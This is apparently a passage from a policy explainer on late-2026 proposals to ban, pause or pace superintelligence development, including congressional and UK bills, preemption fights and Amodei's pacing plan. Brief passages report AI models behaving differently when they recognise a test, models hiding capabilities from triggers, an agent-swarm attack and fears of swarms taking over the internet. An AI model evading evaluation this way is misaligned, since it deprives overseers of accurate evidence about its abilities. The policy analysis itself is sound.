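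The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The new department would have to work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause without one, which leaves it open to the complaint, made by ITIF and others, that China would carry on. Congress can tell a president to seek a treaty, but it cannot make a reluctant president negotiate seriously.

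### The moratorium on data centres

Sanders had already introduced a different kind of halt, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, 25 March 2026), which would stop construction and upgrades at AI data centres. He launched the proposal with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and its supporters said it would allow time to write strong federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

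The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or equipment that can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. That could include a large scientific computing centre that does no AI work.

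The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the wealth AI produces, and prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and get the consent of affected communities. The bill's opening findings quote Geoffrey Hinton on the risk of extinction, but solving alignment completely would not meet most of these conditions.

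The bill would also ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Perhaps no country, including the United States, has such laws, so the ban would stop nearly all of these exports as soon as it took effect. This would make it harder for foreign companies to take over the work, and it would cost American chipmakers most of their foreign sales of AI hardware.

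### Alex Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence, with ControlAI's support. It is a private member's bill, which means it comes from a backbencher, not the government. Its introduction counts as the first reading. At the second reading, MPs decide whether they agree with the bill's principle. It must then pass detailed scrutiny and go through the House of Lords.

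Few private members' bills get that far, because the Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for them, opponents can use up the time by talking, and any bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses. If Sobel's bill passed, it would have less immediate effect on the industry than an American law, because most of the companies closest to superintelligence are based in the United States. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

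ControlAI has also given US congressional offices a draft bill. It has a narrower aim than either of Sanders's bills, because the group wants to ban only superintelligence.

| Activity in the US | Ban on superintelligence alone, as ControlAI wants | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger successor to Astra in an existing data centre | Allowed, unless it would be superintelligent | Stopped | Allowed |
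| Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed | Allowed, unless it has banned capabilities | Allowed |
| Retraining a released frontier model to fix a fault | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| Building a data centre to run existing models | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

ControlAI's approach would cost companies the least and would be the easiest to defend to someone who likes today's AI, but it would depend entirely on a regulator recognising a superintelligence before a company finished building it. The pause would not depend on this, but it would also stop many harmless systems. The moratorium would slow the industry by limiting its hardware, but a company could still build superintelligence in any data centre that was large enough, so it is the least well targeted of the three for someone who mainly fears extinction.

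### After the midterm elections

The House sent Casar's bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate sent both of Sanders's bills to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both versions of the superintelligence ban were still in committee in November. Casar, Sanders, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, have led the campaign for the ban. All three caucus with the Democrats, though Sanders is an independent.

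Republican support would help, but it does not guarantee progress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has had sponsors from both parties since 2025. Legisletter lists only one of the 28 members of its Senate committee as a cosponsor, and shows no action since the day the committee received the bill.

Landes reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. Sanders and Casar had said the ban should be a top priority if this happened, and Ansari wants it on the Democratic agenda "on day 1". But every bill that has not become law lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the ban under new bill numbers, and can change its text. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings.

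Even a Democratic majority might not pass this bill. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and more moderate Democrats may prefer something milder. Some people who worry about superintelligence also want a milder approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, saying "a more measured approach is necessary". The sponsors did get support from employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

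November's local votes are weak evidence that the public wants a ban. Landes cites a count of about 45 ballot measures on data centres, including roughly 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services. The results would help Sanders argue for his moratorium, but a senator could reasonably doubt that these voters had superintelligence in mind.

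The ban would also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and then Donald Trump's signature. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He may not have meant what Sanders means by the word, since he said in the same speech that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Whatever he meant, his Executive Order 14409 rules out making companies get a licence before they release a new model, whereas the bill would require federal approval.

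Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach that. Unless Trump changes his mind, the bill is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029. Sanders seems to be planning for that. He told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now", and progressives want Democrats who run for president in 2028 to make the ban a priority.

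Smaller measures have a better chance in the meantime. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Congress could also add a provision to a defence or spending bill that the president needs. A rule requiring companies to be able to shut their models down might pass this way, but Trump would probably veto the whole bill if it included a permanent ban on superintelligence.

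### What can a constituent ask for at each stage?

No single legislator can pass the ban, so a useful request depends on where the bill is in the legislative process.

| Stage | Who decides | What a constituent can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsors reintroduce the bill | The sponsors and anyone who joins them | Sponsor the new version from the start, and clarify its definitions |
| Committee | The chair, then the committee's members | Hold a hearing, and vote to send the bill to the full chamber |
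| House vote | Majority leaders, then all members | Schedule a vote, and vote yes |
| Senate vote | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority | Vote to end debate as well as for the bill |
| Veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | Vote to override, especially if the legislator is a Republican |

December 2026 is an unusually good time to request changes to the bill's text, because the sponsors have to issue a new version anyway. Someone who likes the ban but worries about the rule against modifying existing models could ask for an exception for safety research. A letter asking for support for H.R. 10538 will be out of date within weeks, because the bill will need a new number. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, will also need one if it has not passed.

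At the committee stage, messages matter most when they come from constituents of the chair or another committee member. Other voters can ask their own legislators to cosponsor the bill, which gives the chair a reason to think a hearing would be worthwhile. Cosponsoring is easy for a legislator and does not guarantee a vote for the final text, but it puts the legislator's position on record, so constituents can ask about it later.

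If Democrats bring the ban to a vote, constituents of Republican legislators may have more influence on its fate than constituents of progressives, who will probably vote for it anyway. The experiments in Michigan and New Hampshire suggest that calls and emails can sway legislators on obscure bills, but they give much less reason to expect a Republican to defy Trump on a famous one. Constituents might get further by asking Republican legislators to support talks with China on inspections and safety standards, which Representative Ro Khanna has called for and which would not require a vote for Sanders's bill.

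In Britain, constituents who want Sobel's bill to pass could ask their MP to be in the Commons for its second reading and to press ministers to give it more time. Attendance matters because MPs usually spend Fridays in their constituencies, and supporters of a private member's bill need at least 100 votes to stop opponents from talking until time runs out.

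## Should legislators act before alignment is solved?

A legislator who accepts the case for a halt still has to decide when to vote for one. Researchers will probably understand AI much better in a few years, which is a reason to wait, but a company may have built a superintelligence by then.

### How long does a law take?

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, in March 2025, and it takes effect nearly two years later, on 1 January 2027. California took about as long. State senator Scott Wiener proposed a safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, the governor vetoed it that September, and a milder successor, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. The European Union took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law.

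If Congress starts on a bill in January 2027 and takes two years, the law will take effect in early 2029. Amodei feared in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Even if the swarm arrived a year later, it would still come before the law took effect. Amodei wrote that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

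Governments can move faster after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though many members had little time to read it. A disaster caused by superintelligence might leave nobody to legislate, and a smaller one might produce an equally hasty law. Legislators who want to wait could draft and debate a bill now and postpone the vote. That would avoid most of the haste, but it would work only if they got a clear warning while they could still act.

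Legislators don't need to know how to make something safe before they forbid it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as a case of regulating a powerful technology before it had fully developed. Hunt could have made the point more strongly, because the British act of 1990 banned something nobody could yet do. It made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and researchers did not come close to that limit until 2016.

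However, nobody has a test for superintelligence as simple as counting 14 days. Parliament was also slower than Hunt suggests, passing the act 12 years after the first IVF baby was born. Hunt's other precedents, a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, came decades after armies had the weapons. They are evidence that countries can agree to limit a known danger, but not that they will do so in advance.

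### What could go wrong with an early law?

Legislators who act early might write rules that don't fit future AI models. A commentary in Lawfare warns that many state and federal bills carry this risk because their definitions treat AI as a fixed technology. The EU had this problem with the 2021 draft of its AI Act, which sorted AI systems by what people used them for. That works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a chatbot with thousands of uses, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

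A numerical threshold can also turn out to be wrong. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, according to The Decoder, officials would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace limits on computing power with limits on what a model can do. This would let officials correct a bad threshold, but only if they recognized that it was wrong.

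Another worry is that rules favour the companies that already lead. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of strict states. Most frontier AI proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

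A halt would help incumbents more than an audit law would. If companies could keep selling their existing models but nobody could train a better one, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no new rivals at the frontier until the halt ended. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably accept this, but legislators should expect other companies to complain.

An early law might also push research abroad. This risk is greatest with a national halt, because a company can meet lighter requirements, such as publishing a safety plan or admitting an auditor, without moving its laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and others who want international rules have good reason to care which country goes first, since other governments might be less willing to copy a strict law that has driven a company away.

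Finally, a failed bill might harden opposition to later ones, though two recent efforts survived defeat. Utah's HB 286 would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, unseated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring the bill back. California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. These examples may not be typical, because people are less likely to remember efforts that ended in defeat.

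### Collingridge's dilemma

Both sides are arguing about a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

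Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and the companies that make them can pay for lobbyists, so existing AI is difficult to restrict. Superintelligence is still easy to restrict because nobody depends on a product that doesn't exist. This is a good argument for banning it before anyone sells it, even for people who think it is too late to restrict ordinary chatbots.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His advice favours a ban, since a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, but people might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

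A ban can also become hard to correct. The agency enforcing it would have staff whose jobs depended on the ban, and companies with the best permitted models might lobby to keep it. An international treaty would be even harder to undo. Legislators who take Collingridge's advice should therefore prefer a ban that expires unless they renew it.

### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The report describes a related problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. As quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), it says AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable but evidence about their risks "is slow to emerge". Legislators who act early may adopt rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. One Giant Leap's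 *The AI evidence dilemma* frames this as a question of how much evidence people should need before they act.

Collingridge worried that people would lose the power to change a technology while they learned about it. The evidence dilemma would remain even if they kept that power, because the danger might arrive before useful evidence does, and then waiting would not have helped.

AI makes that harder to count on, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The experts also think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030, as the law firm Wiggin notes. Legislators therefore cannot know whether they have two years or ten left to gather evidence.

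The report appeared in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack gave legislators a large piece of new evidence. Anyone who still wants to wait should be able to say what further evidence would persuade them and when they expect to see it, because waiting without an answer amounts to deciding not to act.

### What could legislators do with what they know now?

A ban is only one of the options, and several milder ones require much less knowledge.

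| Option | What the law would do | What legislators need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audits | Make developers publish safety plans, report incidents and admit outside auditors | Which developers to cover |
| Capability trigger | Make developers add safeguards or stop when a model can do something dangerous | Which abilities are dangerous, and how to measure them |
| Licensing | Make developers get approval before training or release | What evidence shows that a model is safe enough |
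| Means to stop later | Give officials the legal power and technical tools to halt development | Who may order a halt, and how they would enforce it |

Three states have passed AI laws without waiting for alignment to be solved. California's SB 53, a transparency law, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those earning over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and Illinois has passed SB 315.

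A company can satisfy a transparency law without becoming safer. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

Outside auditors make this harder if they are independent. Under Anthropic's June framework, officials would rate evaluators and have a system for assigning them so that companies could not pick the most lenient. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let companies pay auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That rule would prevent outright bribery, but an auditor who wanted the contract again the next year would still have a reason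 to be lenient.

A capability trigger is more demanding. Legislators could require a developer whose model can do a specified dangerous thing to stop until it has a specified safeguard. They could pass such a law before the danger exists, and companies that never reach the trigger would lose almost nothing. The trigger fails if the test misses the ability or the model hides it, and somebody still has to decide which safeguard would be enough.

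Anthropic's October draft used a different trigger, based on likely harm. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could stop a model's development or use.

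Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused that much harm. These incidents could still be evidence that worse harm was close, but the department would have to prove it. If a system might improve itself quickly, officials probably wouldn't have proof of imminent danger until very little time was left. A capability trigger would apply earlier, but it would also stop some models that would have done no harm.

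Licensing is the most demanding option for legislators short of a ban, because the regulator would face the same unsolved question as scientists deciding when to lift a halt. A legislature could still require a licence and refuse to grant any until somebody answered that question, which would amount to a conditional ban.

Preparing the means to stop requires the least agreement, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can agree that governments should be able to. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for roughly this. Some of the tools for checking data centres will take years to develop, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs them will get them too late.

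The US government can already stop a company in some circumstances. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A clear statute would specify who can give such an order, on what grounds and for how long. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders as well as protecting the public from companies. But Anthropic's October draft would have barred most agencies from giving such orders, so it might have left the government with less power than it had in June.

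### Amodei's plan for pacing

By September, Amodei thought it was time to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn plenty from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

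His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, because competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products.
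3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had also endorsed the essay, later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's proposal omits most of what Amodei asked for. It also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

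Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October. Zvi welcomes this but says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, because both want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access can still catch some broken promises, but a company that chooses what they see can hide others.

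On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. The government could block a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will join them. Moving staff is a better sign of seriousness than an essay, because they could otherwise work on making Anthropic's models more capable.

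### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next would slow companies more than the 14 days Anthropic plans to try. If a company takes b days to use one model to build the next, must wait w days before it starts, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, the wait reduces its pace by a fraction w / (b + w).

| Waiting period | If building the next model takes 180 days | If it takes 30 days |
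|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% slower | 32% slower |
| 60 days | 25% slower | 67% slower |
| 90 days | 33% slower | 75% slower |

The building times are invented. The percentages are upper limits because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. But the example shows why a waiting period is a sensible precaution against recursive self-improvement. The faster AI systems can build their successors, the more a fixed wait slows them down. A wait of 90 days limits a company to about four generations a year, however quickly its AI works.

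Amodei's plan does not limit how big a step each generation takes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Four very large steps a year could be far more dangerous than the industry's present pace.

### Does slowing down leave the danger in place?

Miotti claims that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. His colleague Alex Amadori makes a related objection to Amodei's earlier policy essay, from June. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, he argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide because restricting its deployment is not enough.

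Whether Miotti is right depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose companies would build a dangerous system in two years at the present pace, and researchers need four years to learn how to control it. Halving the pace would give researchers just enough time. If they need 40 years, companies would have to slow to a twentieth of that pace, which would be almost a halt, and if nobody can ever solve alignment, no slowdown would be enough.

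Slowing AI development makes sense if a year or two of extra work would make a large difference, as Amodei thinks, but makes little sense if alignment could take generations, as MIRI thinks. Still, the claim that a slowdown would "do nothing" is too strong, because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and a slowdown raises the chance that researchers finish in time. It could also give governments longer to negotiate a halt.

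Unlike a halt, pacing has the disadvantage that someone must repeatedly judge whether safety has kept up. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that regulators will approve dangerous models because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. Companies would then continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". A bad approval could be worse than none if it made the public stop worrying.

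In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. According to Common Dreams, Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security specialist at Harvard, told Amodei to cancel Anthropic's plans to go public if he was serious.

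Neither criticism makes his argument wrong, since a self-interested proposal can still reduce the risk. But both are good reasons for elected legislators to decide how fast companies may develop AI. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil and criminal liability for companies whose systems break the law. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability and says complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

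### The White House prefers voluntary rules

President Trump does not want a slowdown. He told a reporter in September that "It's going to be fine" and that his main worry about AI was falling behind China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". That is partly fair, because Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China.

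Trump set out his administration's approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

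This is a weak capability trigger. It measures only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous in some other way might not qualify. It also leads to an offer of early access rather than any duty. Companies have a harder time training their models to pass classified tests, but outside researchers cannot check whether the tests are any good.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

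The one real advantage of voluntary rules is speed. The June order gave officials 60 days to design their framework, and companies signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay. No legislature would have moved that fast. But a company can drop a voluntary promise just as quickly, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its word could endanger the public. Voluntary rules are therefore a reasonable stopgap while Congress writes a law, but having them is a poor reason not to write one.

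### Should Congress override state laws?

Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, which means using federal law to override state laws. Preemption affects when AI laws take effect, because states have so far acted faster than Congress, and a broad federal law could stop them.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress, which has the authority to eliminate state laws, and through executive order. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, but Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were promoting new language four months later. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy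 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Over 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze, and one of them, Fiefia, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

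In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws. In return, it would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

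Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count, and a company that operates nationwide has to follow all the laws that apply to it. CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

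The cost argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. Few companies train models using more than 10^26 operations, and those that do can afford to follow three or four state laws. A small business that uses a chatbot would have more reason to complain about 50 sets of rules, but SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Amodei supports something similar. A floor suits a technology that nobody understands well, because a state can fill a gap in the federal rules without waiting for Congress. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and courts would have to decide what counts as stricter, which could be hard for a law that requires more reporting but fewer audits.

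Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill like this.

### Does demanding a ban help or harm weaker measures?

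Campaigners for a ban often hope it will make milder rules look moderate. The radical flank experiments offer little support for this, because radical tactics helped moderate groups but radical demands alone did not. But the experiments measured public opinion about activists, and legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

The autumn of 2026 at least fits the hopeful view. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, putting the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much stronger rules than the draft contained, and Trahan was strengthening the FRONTIER Act. But the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the midterm elections could explain all of this without the ban. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data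 centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Proposing a ban could also harm weaker measures. Opponents can describe any safety bill as the first step towards a ban, and legislators who have voted for a ban with no chance of passing may feel they have done enough. Companies can present weak proposals as a sensible compromise between a ban and nothing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" when it leaked, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After Amodei's November essay he was much harsher, and said Anthropic's lobbying had never matched its leaders' opinions.

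Legislators can vote for both a ban and an audit law. An audit law, the power to shut models down and research on verification would all help a government that later decided on a halt. But a weak bill that stops states from passing stricter rules, or bars agencies from halting a dangerous model, could make a later halt harder to achieve than if Congress had passed nothing. Supporters of a halt have good reason to oppose such a bill, even when the rest of it is an improvement.
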